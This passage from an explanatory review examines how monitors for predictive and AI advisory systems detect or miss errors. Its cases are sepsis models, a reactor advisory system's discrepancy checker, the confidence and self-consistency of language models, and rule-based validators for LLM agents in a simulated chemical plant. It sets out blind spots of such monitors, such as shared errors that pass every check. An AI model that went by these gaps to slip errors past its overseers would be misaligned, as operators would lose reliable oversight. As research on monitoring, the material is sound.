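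The result also depends on which scores a hospital counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they used every score. Staff see scores throughout a patient's stay and do not know in advance which will be the highest, so a monitor that tests only the highest one can make the advice look more dependable than it is in use.

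### When treatment changes the outcome

A correct prediction can look wrong when doctors act on it. Suppose a program correctly gives 400 patients a 10 percent risk of an event, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Twenty patients have the event instead of the predicted 40, a difference of 3.3 standard deviations, so the program appears to overestimate risk when its predictions are checked against outcomes. If the hospital then lowers the predictions to 5 percent, doctors may stop treating similar patients, and their risk would return to 10 percent.

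*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model called T-MACS, describes how using the model changes both the mix of patients and the association between inputs and outcomes, so its measured performance declines even if the original predictions were sound.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 study of Epic's second version, patients counted as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ failure and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient may be counted as having sepsis partly because the model predicted it. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four health systems, which suggests that the effect was not large, but alerts could still have changed how individual patients were counted.

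To tell a wrong prediction from a successful treatment, a hospital has to record who saw the warning and what they did. It can then compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, although doctors usually have reasons for treating one and not the other. Withholding some warnings at random would give a cleaner comparison, but may be unethical if the warnings help. A hospital can also run a model silently, calculating scores without showing them, as the four health systems did with Epic's first version after they introduced the second. A silent model doesn't influence treatment, but other alerts still can.

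### Monitoring policy in the United States

In *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for advice on how to monitor AI-enabled devices once they are in clinical use. The request followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisory committee. The FDA defines data drift broadly, including changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and health care infrastructure, and notes that developers often test devices only on past data or fixed benchmarks.

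The agency asked hospitals and companies which performance measures they use, how they combine automatic monitoring with expert review, and where they get outcome data. It also asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. Comments were due by December 1, 2025.

The request was not draft or final guidance and did not propose new rules. In a January 2026 review, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Okunola writes that US and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift. She adds that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine monitoring. Kolla and colleagues want regulators to set limits for acceptable drift and require regular audits. They also want hospitals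 to alert users of a risk score in real time when a drop in its performance is likely to affect care.

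## Self-checks in an advisory system for reactor operators

A nuclear reactor responds to a change in pump speed within seconds, so an advisory system can recommend an action, predict its effect and compare the prediction with the plant's response while the operator still has time to step in. The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) is a research system that works this way. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) presented its first version in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*. Despite its name, NAMAC recommends actions to operators, who decide whether to take them.

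The researchers test NAMAC on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a research reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Two pumps drive the sodium through the core. If one pump loses torque (turning force), less sodium flows and the fuel can overheat. Under the reactor's emergency procedure, operators first try to restore normal conditions and shut the reactor down if they can't. NAMAC looks for a way to restore the flow by running the other pump harder.

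NAMAC's situation model consists mostly of neural networks, which learn relationships from examples. Real accidents are too rare to supply enough of these, so the researchers simulate accidents with GOTHIC, a program that models the flow of fluids and heat in a plant. *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes an improved version built using databases of about 12,000 simulated accidents. The researchers call the networks "digital twins" because the networks imitate the physical plant.

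### From sensor readings to a recommendation

NAMAC produces a recommendation in four steps:

| Step | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Sodium temperatures at three places | Estimated temperatures of the fuel and its metal cladding |
| Strategy inventory | Estimated fuel temperature and the limits of the pumps | Possible ways to increase the working pump's torque |
| Prognosis | Recent plant history and each possible strategy | Predicted fuel temperature, core power and other values |
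| Strategy assessment | The predictions for every strategy | The strategy with the highest score |

Sensors can't easily measure the temperature at the center of the fuel, so NAMAC's diagnosis network estimates it from the temperatures of the sodium coolant as it enters and leaves the core. The peak fuel temperature is normally about 606°C, and the operational limit is 685°C. The network's typical error on the training data was 1.4°C. When Lin and colleagues added random noise of 0.1 percent to the outlet temperature, less than half a degree, the typical error rose to about 14°C.

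In a demonstration, one pump began to fail after 10 seconds, and NAMAC began its calculation at 20 seconds. The strategy inventory narrowed 300 combinations of a starting time and a final torque for the other pump to 245. NAMAC also needs a value for how far the failing pump's torque will fall. The diagnosis is supposed to supply this value, but the researchers assumed it for the demonstration.

The prognosis network then predicted the effect of each strategy up to the end of a 250-second period. It predicts one moment at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. It needs a few seconds of plant history to start from. Its typical error in fuel temperature was 47°C with no history and about 3°C with five seconds of history.

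NAMAC ranks the strategies by scoring every second of the predicted period. A strategy earns 5 points for each second the fuel is between 600 and 615°C, earns 1 point up to 685°C, and loses 10 points above that. NAMAC scores core power the same way, with limits at 10 and 20 percent from normal, and pump torque, with limits at 25 and 50 percent. It combines the three scores with equal weights. The highest-scoring strategy raised the second pump's torque to about 12 percent above normal, starting at 68 seconds. The network predicted that the fuel would reach at most 608.7°C and that power would stay within 2 percent of normal.

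With equal weights, a second with the fuel above its limit is penalized as much as a second with power more than 20 percent off. Few operators would consider the two equally bad. Lin and colleagues call the rewards synthetic and the ranges arbitrary, and say the weights in real operation should reflect the relative importance of each goal.

### The discrepancy checker

The discrepancy checker tests whether the plant responds to a recommended action as NAMAC predicted. When NAMAC recommends an action, it stores the predicted fuel temperature and core power. If the operator accepts the recommendation, the checker compares these predictions with later values at 100 and 200 seconds. Sensors measure the core power, but the fuel temperature again comes from the diagnosis network.

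For each quantity the checker calculates

ζ = √[ (1/N) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² ] / x₀

Here x̂ᵢ is the predicted value at moment i, xᵢ is the measured or diagnosed value, N is the number of moments compared, and x₀ is the value at the start. If ζ is above 10 percent for either quantity, the checker calls for a scram, a rapid emergency shutdown. A scram doesn't require anyone to find out which part of NAMAC was wrong, but an unnecessary one stops power production.

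In the original design, the checker alerts the operator and recommends the scram. In the 2021 tests, the program sent the command directly to the simulated plant, so the tests did not include an operator responding to the alert.

In the demonstration, the discrepancy in core power was 0.6 percent at the first check and 0.9 percent at the second. For fuel temperature it was 0.5 and 0.4 percent. All four were within the limit, so the reactor kept running, and errors ten times as large would still have passed. Lin and colleagues chose this fixed limit for demonstration purposes. Unlike an innovation test, the check does not account for how uncertain the prediction was.

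For fuel temperature, 10 percent is about 61°C. In the database the training examples came from, this temperature stayed between 92 and 107 percent of normal, so a network that always predicted the normal value would have passed the fuel check in every case. The power check is harder to pass, because core power in the same database ranged from 60 to 110 percent of normal.

Averaging the error over time can also hide a recent change. Suppose core power matches the prediction for 160 seconds after the recommendation, then differs from it by 25 percent for the last 20 seconds before a check. The discrepancy over the whole 180 seconds is 25 × √(20/180) = 8.3 percent, which is below the limit.

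### Forty-six simulated pump failures

Lin and colleagues then ran 46 simulated pump failures that differed in how much torque the pump lost and how quickly. The discrepancy in fuel temperature stayed below 10 percent in all of them. Three cases exceeded the limit, apparently in core power, although the paper prints the symbol for fuel temperature in both places. In all three, the pump lost all its torque at 10 percent a second.

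Prediction errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque or lost it faster than 5 percent a second. When the torques of the pumps differ greatly, sodium can flow backward through the weaker one, and small changes in torque can have large effects. NAMAC's predictions were therefore least accurate for severe failures, when an operator would most need advice.

The researchers also compared the points that NAMAC predicted for its chosen strategy with the points the strategy earned in the simulator. The error was within 20 percent in three-quarters of the cases for fuel temperature, but in only half for core power, partly because the power score drops abruptly from 5 points to 1 when power is more than 10 percent away from normal. If NAMAC predicts a deviation of 9.9 percent and the true deviation is 10.1 percent, the prediction is nearly perfect, but the score is wrong by 4 points. When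 the researchers widened the ranges to 15 and 30 percent, the average error in the power score fell from 107 percent to 0.4 percent, although the predictions of core power had not improved.

### Data coverage assessment

The networks in the first version of NAMAC were trained only on accidents in which a pump lost half its speed. *On the Formalization of Development and Assessment Process for Digital Twins* (Lin, Bao and Dinh, 2020) reports that the system's recommendations were reasonable for such accidents, but in others could be too cautious or lead to component failure. The discrepancy checker can detect a problem only after an operator has acted on the advice, so a warning beforehand would be useful.

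Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, developed a check for this purpose. Instead of measuring distance from the training data, as many out-of-distribution tests do, they obtain several estimates of the same fuel temperature, for instance by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. The spread of their estimates is

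σ = √[ (1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ² ]

M is the number of estimates, μₘ is each estimate and μ is their average. If five networks estimate 603, 604, 605, 606 and 607°C, the standard deviation σ is 1.4°C. If they estimate 590, 600, 615, 640 and 660°C, σ is 26°C. When σ exceeds a threshold, the system classifies the conditions as not covered by the training data.

To test this, Wang and colleagues counted a condition as covered by the training data if the diagnosis was close to GOTHIC's value. Their results therefore show how well the spread predicts error, not whether the training data contained similar accidents.

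In the first test, they used simple networks and 13 simulated accidents. They set the threshold so that 99 percent of the spreads in the training data fell below it, and chose the largest acceptable error in the same way. One version of the check accepted 125 of 6,376 inaccurate estimates (2 percent) and rejected 197 of 4,295 accurate ones (5 percent). These results are good, but the estimates come from successive moments in only 13 accidents, so they are far from thousands of independent tests.

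The second test used networks that take the recent history of the plant into account, and 14 more complicated accidents. The same way of setting the thresholds worked less well, so Wang and colleagues adjusted them. The results for the best version, a set of ten networks, were:

| Thresholds | Inaccurate estimates let through | Accurate estimates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the training data | 978 | 459 |
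| Acceptable error changed to 1.5°C | 0 | 1,805 |
| Acceptable spread increased as well | 3 | 86 |

In the second row, the missed errors disappeared because more estimates counted as accurate, although the estimates and their spreads had not changed. Increasing the acceptable spread then did improve the check, which rejected far fewer accurate estimates and let through only three inaccurate ones. However, Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same 14 accidents on which they report the results. The last row shows that a good threshold existed for these accidents, but a designer would have to choose one before the next accident. The best threshold was well above the spreads in the training data, and Wang and colleagues advise caution with such values.

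### The trustworthiness model

*Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) combines the developers' results from the discrepancy checker, the coverage assessment and many tests of individual networks into two scores, one for how well the researchers had developed NAMAC and one for its condition during operation.

They also changed the discrepancy checker to call for a scram if the coverage assessment finds that the training data don't cover the plant's current state. The checker also now compares the predicted and observed values at the moment of the check instead of averaging the error over the time since the recommendation. The new comparison would catch the recent change in core power in the earlier example, but would miss an error that appeared and disappeared between checks.

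For the development score, Wang and colleagues graded eight parts of the work. A high grade counts as 100 percent, a medium grade as 70 and a low grade as 20. The comparison of GOTHIC with real experiments got a low grade, partly because it did not include the peak fuel temperature, the quantity on which NAMAC's advice depends most. The researchers then calculated weighted averages:

| Part | Score | Weight |
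|---|---|---|
| Quality of the training data | 45% | 40% |
| Training of the networks | 85% | 30% |
| Testing of the networks and the whole system | 20% | 20% |
| Suitability of the requirements | 100% (assumed) | 10% |

These add up to 57.5 percent for the networks. Wang and colleagues gave the structure of the system 100 percent, again assuming that it was adequate. They combined the two figures to get 70 percent, which implies a weight of about 30 percent for the structure. If so, more than half of the 70 percent comes from two things that they assumed rather than assessed.

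The score during operation comes from a Bayesian network with six conditions. The core power and fuel temperature must both be close enough to their predictions, the sensors must work, and the training data must cover the plant's current state. The data must also have covered its recent history when NAMAC estimated the fuel and cladding temperatures for the recommendation. If all six conditions hold, the probability that NAMAC gives correct recommendations is

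0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.79

The first two factors are the researchers' confidence in the 10 percent limits for core power and fuel temperature. The third is their confidence in measurements from working sensors, and the rest are their confidence that the diagnosis is accurate when the coverage assessment accepts the conditions.

If any condition fails, the network sets the probability to zero. With these fixed factors, the score can only be 79 percent or 0, so an operator could learn from it only whether all the conditions held. Wang and colleagues treat 79 percent as a lower limit because a recommendation might still be correct when a condition fails.

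The factor of 0.99 also depends on the kind of accident, because it is the share of accepted estimates that were accurate in a particular set of tests. In the 2023 study, three of the accidents were very different from the training data because the second pump never sped up to compensate. One version of the coverage assessment accepted only seven estimates in those accidents, and four of the seven were inaccurate. A high overall success rate may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the rare estimates that the check accepts in unfamiliar conditions.

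Wang and colleagues tested the model with a sensitivity analysis. They drew a million random sets of grades or confidence values and measured how much each grade or value affected the result. For the score during operation, confidence in the discrepancy limits mattered most, mainly because they had let it vary more. When all the factors varied over the same range, they mattered equally. This analysis can help developers decide what to improve first, but it does not test whether about 79 percent of the recommendations with that score are correct.

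### A checker built on GPT

In *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker*, Athe, Lin and Dinh (2024) explored whether a language model could perform the checker's task and also answer operators' questions. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and wrote a short information file with definitions and two rules. Each sensor reading must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and the diagnosed fuel temperature must stay below a safety limit. If a value breaks either rule, the model should warn that the situation is outside NAMAC's training data and recommend a scram.

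These rules are simpler than the original check because they don't compare the plant's response with a prediction. If NAMAC predicted a fuel temperature of 609°C and the diagnosis was 680°C, the original checker could detect the difference, but the second rule would not apply until 685°C. Limits on individual readings can also miss combinations of readings that are individually normal but physically impossible together, which is why Wang and colleagues had decided against using such limits to judge coverage.

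In one setup, Athe and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few minutes of additional training on the file. The resulting model recommended a scram whatever variable name and value they entered, so it would never miss a dangerous state but was useless for deciding when to shut down. It also usually gave wrong answers when they asked for the limits themselves, and some of its answers to general questions about NAMAC contained invented information.

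In another setup, the software looked up relevant passages in the file and added them to each question. The researchers tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both setups, they typed in questions and sensor values by hand and did not connect the models to NAMAC or the plant simulator.

The limits must also be kept up to date, whatever software applies them. The file's minimum for the sodium temperature at the core inlet was 380°C, a value from the first version of NAMAC. In the improved simulator of 2021, the normal temperature there is 344°C, so a checker that followed the file correctly would call for a scram during normal operation.

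Athe and colleagues call the work a preliminary feasibility study. They say that developers would need to test such a checker extensively and analyze its reliability, because a reactor accident has severe consequences and these models are opaque. A few lines of ordinary code can compare a temperature with a limit and give the same answer every time, so a language model adds little to that part of the task, although models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might apply the rules more reliably.

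The team has since proposed using a language model to explain NAMAC's recommendations to operators (Athe, Cittadino and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*). They cite language models' weak reasoning and tendency to invent information, and propose a structured database of facts about NAMAC and the plant to keep the explanations accurate.

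### Failures that pass every check

In the 2021 tests, the GOTHIC model that had produced the training data also simulated the reactor. Lin and colleagues did this to avoid inconsistencies, but it means that the tests measured how well the networks imitate GOTHIC. The tests show that the parts of NAMAC work together and that its predictions are close for most simulated pump failures, but not how well it would advise the operators of a real reactor. The researchers also paused the simulator while NAMAC calculated, so the tests don't show whether its advice would arrive in time.

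Suppose that, at the same sodium temperatures, the fuel in a real reactor is 80°C hotter than in GOTHIC. In the demonstration, the prognosis network would still predict a peak of about 609°C, and the diagnosis network's estimate would match, because both networks were trained on GOTHIC data. The real peak would be about 689°C, which is above the limit. If core power also followed the prediction, the discrepancy checker would detect no discrepancy. The sodium temperatures would resemble the training data, so the coverage assessment would accept them, and the trustworthiness score would stay at 79 percent. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty also compared two estimates that shared the same error.

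A faulty thermometer could also go unnoticed if its readings were wrong but plausible. These readings would change the diagnosis, and the conditions could still seem covered. The trustworthiness model includes a condition that the sensors work, but NAMAC had no detector for failed sensors in 2024. Wang and colleagues assumed that such a detector would recognize every failure.

The 2021 diagnosis considered only one kind of accident, a partial loss of flow. A blockage in a small part of the core might overheat some of the fuel while barely changing the average temperature of the sodium flowing out. The checks can also miss bad advice whose effects NAMAC predicts correctly. For example, if the scoring puts power production ahead of a safe fuel temperature, the plant may still respond to the advice as predicted.

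Testing NAMAC on a second simulator, developed independently of GOTHIC, could reveal some of the errors that the networks learned from GOTHIC. Measuring fuel temperature without relying on the diagnosis network would be even better, at least in an experimental reactor.

The most recent of these papers, *Explainable discrepancy checker and diagnosis for digital Twin-based supervisory control system*, describes a checker that identifies the likely main causes of a discrepancy and recommends changes to the model's settings. Its developers tested it first on an artificial temperature-control problem and then on a virtual heat-delivery system, where it reduced the mismatch between predictions and measurements. None of the papers reports a study with reactor operators or a trial at a working plant.

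## Decision support built on language models

NAMAC stores a predicted fuel temperature, which its discrepancy checker can compare with a later one. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its general knowledge of tanks and pumps is spread across billions of numbers called weights, which developers set during training. Its information about the current case is the text it has been given, such as a question, a maintenance log and sensor readings. If an operator asks why the pressure in a tank has dropped and the program answers that there is a leak, it usually has no stored variable for the tank's state and no predicted pressure with a variance, so a monitor cannot calculate an innovation.

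The program does compute a probability for each next word, but this measures how well the word continues the text. "Leak" can have a probability near 1 because the program's previous sentences point to a leak. In tests of small models, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this probability was about as high when an answer differed from the model's most common answer as when it matched.

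Both parts of this situation model can go out of date. The weights reflect texts written before training ended, and the log may still describe a valve that a technician replaced yesterday.

### Stated confidence

The simplest check is to ask the program how sure it is. Researchers usually ask for a percentage, because they would have to convert a word such as "probably" into a number before they could score it.

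ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered calculations, puzzles about physical objects, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no means of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers scored the stated percentages with the Brier score. A program that guesses among four options and always states 25 percent scores

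0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing program. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about the same as a model that assigned 100 percent confidence to every answer and got 37 percent of them wrong.

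The Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, so it doesn't measure either one separately. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models they compare have the same score to three decimal places. The large differences between models are more informative, because they mean a designer has to test the particular model in use.

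Good calibration is also not enough. A program that is right in 80 of 100 cases and states 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't tell which 20 answers to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about language models, and NAMAC's fixed score of 79 percent has the same weakness.

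A model's stated confidence is useful for a single decision only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this on unsolved mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUC was 0.714, clearly better than chance, but the stated probabilities still ranked more than a quarter of the pairs of settled and unsettled conjectures in the wrong order.

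A model's stated confidence can reveal that information is missing when the question itself makes this clear. On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models tended to state 25 percent, which was even lower than their actual success rate. But a log entry that lists a valve as open looks the same after someone closes the valve. The model produces its stated percentage from the same weights and text as its answer, so the percentage is conditional on the log being correct, just as the probabilities in Laskey's small world are conditional on their background assumptions.

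### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A method called self-consistency collects several answers and takes the most common one, and many systems treat the share that agree as a measure of confidence. A related measure, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

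Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If five of ten answers mean "leak", three mean "failed gauge" and two mean "blocked pipe", the entropy is 1.5 bits. If all ten mean "leak", the entropy is 0.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that these methods can detect errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but miss those that the model makes every time. A stale or missing fact shared by all the attempts causes errors of the second kind.

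Suppose one maintenance log in 20 is out of date, and an outdated log leads the language model to the same wrong cause in every answer. With a current log, each answer is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. A single answer is then wrong 24 percent of the time. Taking the majority of 15 answers reduces this to 5.4 percent, but no number of answers can reduce it below 5 percent. When all 15 answers agree, they are wrong about 60 percent of the time, because an outdated log always produces agreement, while a current log produces 15 right answers only 3.5 percent of the time. If each answer were right 95 percent of the time with a current log, about 10 percent of unanimous results would be wrong.

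Researchers have measured the same effect in real models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied questions on which every sampled answer was wrong in the same way, and found that such errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy in that study detected errors that varied with an AUC of 0.88, but consistent errors with an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

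*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that agreement was a weak sign of accuracy, and least reliable for the most overconfident model. When more than 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the shared answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. Some answers agreed on an option's position in the list rather than its content. When the researchers shuffled the options, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent.

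A small model's answers can be unreliable even when they agree most. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that the most agreed-upon answers were right 52.5 percent of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6 percent for a Llama model. The Llama model did better when its answers agreed less. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that two other small models assigned very high probability. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A measure taken from inside the network did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, but a company that rents access to a model often can't see the internal values this measure needs.

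Longer reasoning may not help, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that it makes a model's errors more consistent. Using a second model is more promising. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved error detection with a probe that draws on another model. However, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that confident errors recur in models from different companies. And if both models read the same outdated log, their agreement is as uninformative as the agreement between the two positions on the Royal Majesty. Agreement between models is therefore only a weak reason to trust an answer, though disagreement is still a good reason to check it again.

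### An explicit record to check against

A designer can restore some of the missing state by keeping it outside the language model. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated assistant for planning medical evacuations that works this way. Ordinary software maintains a world model containing a map, landing zones, routes, the location of each casualty record and a log of clearances. When the language model proposes an action, the software applies it to a temporary copy of the world model and changes the original only if the result satisfies the rules.

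One rule forbids landing zones within 4 km of a threat along an unobstructed path. In an example, one landing zone fails because such a path is 3 km long. Another is only 2.5 km from the threat but passes because terrain blocks the only path. The monitor can calculate this from the map, however confident the language model's proposal sounds. But if the threat has moved and nobody has updated the map, the monitor will use the wrong position.

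Documents can also serve as the outside record. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who use a technical manual to identify radars and other electronic equipment in photographs. The software finds up to five relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which cites them in its answer so that the analyst can compare it with the manual. To avoid returning outdated passages, the software clears its stored search results whenever someone changes a document.

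In a pilot study, the system correctly answered eight of ten multiple-choice questions about the manual. Three of the four analysts got all ten right, and the fourth got eight. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer and 20.3 minutes when it also wrote the justifications an analyst would need to check its answers. It got eight right both times. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. They worked without the system, so the study doesn't show whether its citations help analysts notice its errors. Dantas and colleagues plan to add an automatic test of whether each answer is faithful to the retrieved passages, but that test could not show whether the object in a photograph is a radar.

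### Validating actions in a simulated chemical plant

Unlike the GPT-based discrepancy checker for NAMAC, a rule-based validator uses ordinary code to check a proposed action against fixed limits. It does not check the reasoning behind the action. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) combined such limits with a simulator. The study's language models acted without waiting for a person's approval, so the system was not strictly decision support, but the same checks could screen advice before an operator sees it.

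The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that control engineers use as a standard test case. Basic control loops hold it steady, and a safety interlock trips it, or shuts it down, if the pressure, temperature or a liquid level passes a hard limit. Alhazmi prepared 13 scenarios. Five needed no intervention, five always tripped the plant under basic control, and three required a change in product grade that basic control could not follow. Each scenario ran with three patterns of measurement noise, which gave 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. Running these with each of four model configurations gave 156 supervised episodes.

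The software called the language model when a new alarm sounded and at regular intervals, up to 12 times per episode. Each call included a summary of the alarms, trends, distance to each limit and time left before the plant would reach it. The model could test an action in a simulator before proposing it. It then chose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action, such as changing a target value, switching on a ready-made protective control, doing nothing or shutting the plant down. It could not move a valve directly.

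The validator rejected actions that exceeded fixed limits on their size or frequency. For changes to targets and controls, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the change, and rejected the change if it would cause a trip or bring one noticeably closer. After a rejection, the model received the reasons and could revise its proposal once.

| Configuration | Trips in 39 episodes | Proposals rejected for exceeding fixed limits | Episodes with a correct diagnosis at some point |
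|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 27 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 13 | 29 |

The three trips had different causes. In the first, Sonnet-5 at low effort reported a sticking valve when the real problem was an imbalance in the reactants. The imbalance persisted, and a vessel called the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. GLM-5.2 caused the second trip by reacting to a disturbance that would have passed by itself, and its interventions drained the stripper. In the third, GLM-5.2 first reported the right cause, then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. The corrections that followed overfilled the stripper.

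The validator had accepted the actions that led to all three trips. Its simulator did not include the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an unsafe action was safe. The validator also checked one action at a time over a fixed period, while both of GLM-5.2's failures developed over a longer time through a series of actions that each passed.

The problems that the validator did catch were mostly less important, at least for Sonnet-5 at high effort. All three of that configuration's rejected proposals were at or barely beyond a fixed limit, and the six-hour simulation never rejected anything. Alhazmi reran the configuration without the validator, and the plant again stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes. This supports Alhazmi's conclusion that the good results came from the model's decisions, but it also means that the rerun gave no example of the validator preventing a trip.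 The validator may have prevented trips in the other three configurations, which accounted for 50 of the 53 rejected proposals in the table, but Alhazmi did not rerun those without it.

### A safe action and a correct diagnosis

A plant can stay safe even when the diagnosis is wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not trip the plant in any of its 39 episodes, but in ten of them it never reported the correct cause. Alhazmi also tested a simple table of rules, such as reducing production when the pressure becomes critical. The rules kept the plant within its limits as well as the best language model did, but they named the right cause in only two of the 15 episodes that basic control could not handle, while Sonnet-5 at high effort named it in all 15.

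That comparison somewhat overstates the language model's accuracy, because a diagnosis counted as correct if it was right in any of up to 12 attempts. Twelve random choices from the list would include any given diagnosis 65 percent of the time. The final diagnoses were less accurate, and an operator would not know which of several diagnoses to believe. The third trip shows the opposite combination, because the model identified the right cause early on but the plant still tripped.

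The difference between a safe action and a correct diagnosis matters most to an operator after the immediate danger has passed. Reducing production may keep the pressure down whether the cause is a sticking valve or an imbalance in the reactants, but repairing the valve will not correct an imbalance. A validator's approval of an action is therefore little evidence that the explanation displayed beside it is correct. A harmless action may also be unnecessary. In the scenarios that required no intervention, the models intervened in 42 of 60 episodes, and only one of those 42 ended in a trip.

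In the same study, the summary at first listed the target product grade and the measured grade but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Sonnet-5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the grade ended 13.6 percentage points from its target. The three runs agreed, and the validator had no action to reject. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the grade every time. A check on the plant's goals would have found the problem, which a check on its safety limits could not detect.

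These results come from one simulated plant, and every scenario that tripped it under basic control could be solved with protective controls that the model could switch on. Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators.

### Whether tests stay valid after deployment

The language models in the plant study started each episode afresh. Other systems keep memory between sessions, so the situation model that engineers tested is not the one that operators later use. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether a description of an agentic system made before deployment remains valid throughout its service. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own information sources and tools. The researchers reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly from the US, the UK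 and NATO.

In one hypothetical case, a decision support system built on a language model maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the system passes on its earlier observations and its inferences from them without marking which is which. The new officer may then mistake the system's guess about a ship's course for a radar observation. The usual rules do not require a new test, because neither the software nor its version number has changed.

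The Brazilian assistant has a simple form of such memory. When an analyst rejects an answer and adds a comment, the software turns the comment into an instruction for later answers. One comment harmlessly asked for numbered lists, but a mistaken comment about a radar would also change later answers, even though the language model's version stayed the same.

Richard and colleagues suggest several ways to detect changes in a system during service. Engineers can run the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory to learn how much the system's behavior normally varies, and then look for larger changes. They can record where each item in memory came from, so that an operator can distinguish an observation from an inference. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, run it on a sample of current inputs and compare its behavior with the in-service system's.

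Comparing the two copies is most useful for showing that accumulated memory has changed the system's behavior. It does not show which copy is right, so someone still has to check the facts. For example, the system in service may have recorded that a ship has left the area, while the frozen copy still lists it as present. Correcting an error in memory can also be difficult, because the old entry may remain beside its replacement, and summaries or plans based on the old entry may remain after someone deletes it.

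When testing can't settle how a system will behave, Richard and colleagues want its approval to expire under defined conditions and someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They did not test any system, and many of the methods they discuss come from preprints and have not been tried in command and control. They do not specify how large a change in behavior should trigger a new test or a return to an earlier version.

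## Turning warning signals into a verdict on the model

A high conflict value or a low surprise index shows that the evidence fits the model badly, but the operator needs to know whether to follow the system's advice. Suppose a delivery robot has 30 minutes to reach its destination, and the model predicts a 15-minute trip. The robot's wheels turn a fifth slower than the model assumes, so it soon falls behind its predicted position and a monitor reports a mismatch. The trip will take about 19 minutes at that speed, so the advice to send the robot was still right. If the deadline were 17 minutes, the monitor would report the same mismatch, but the robot would arrive late.

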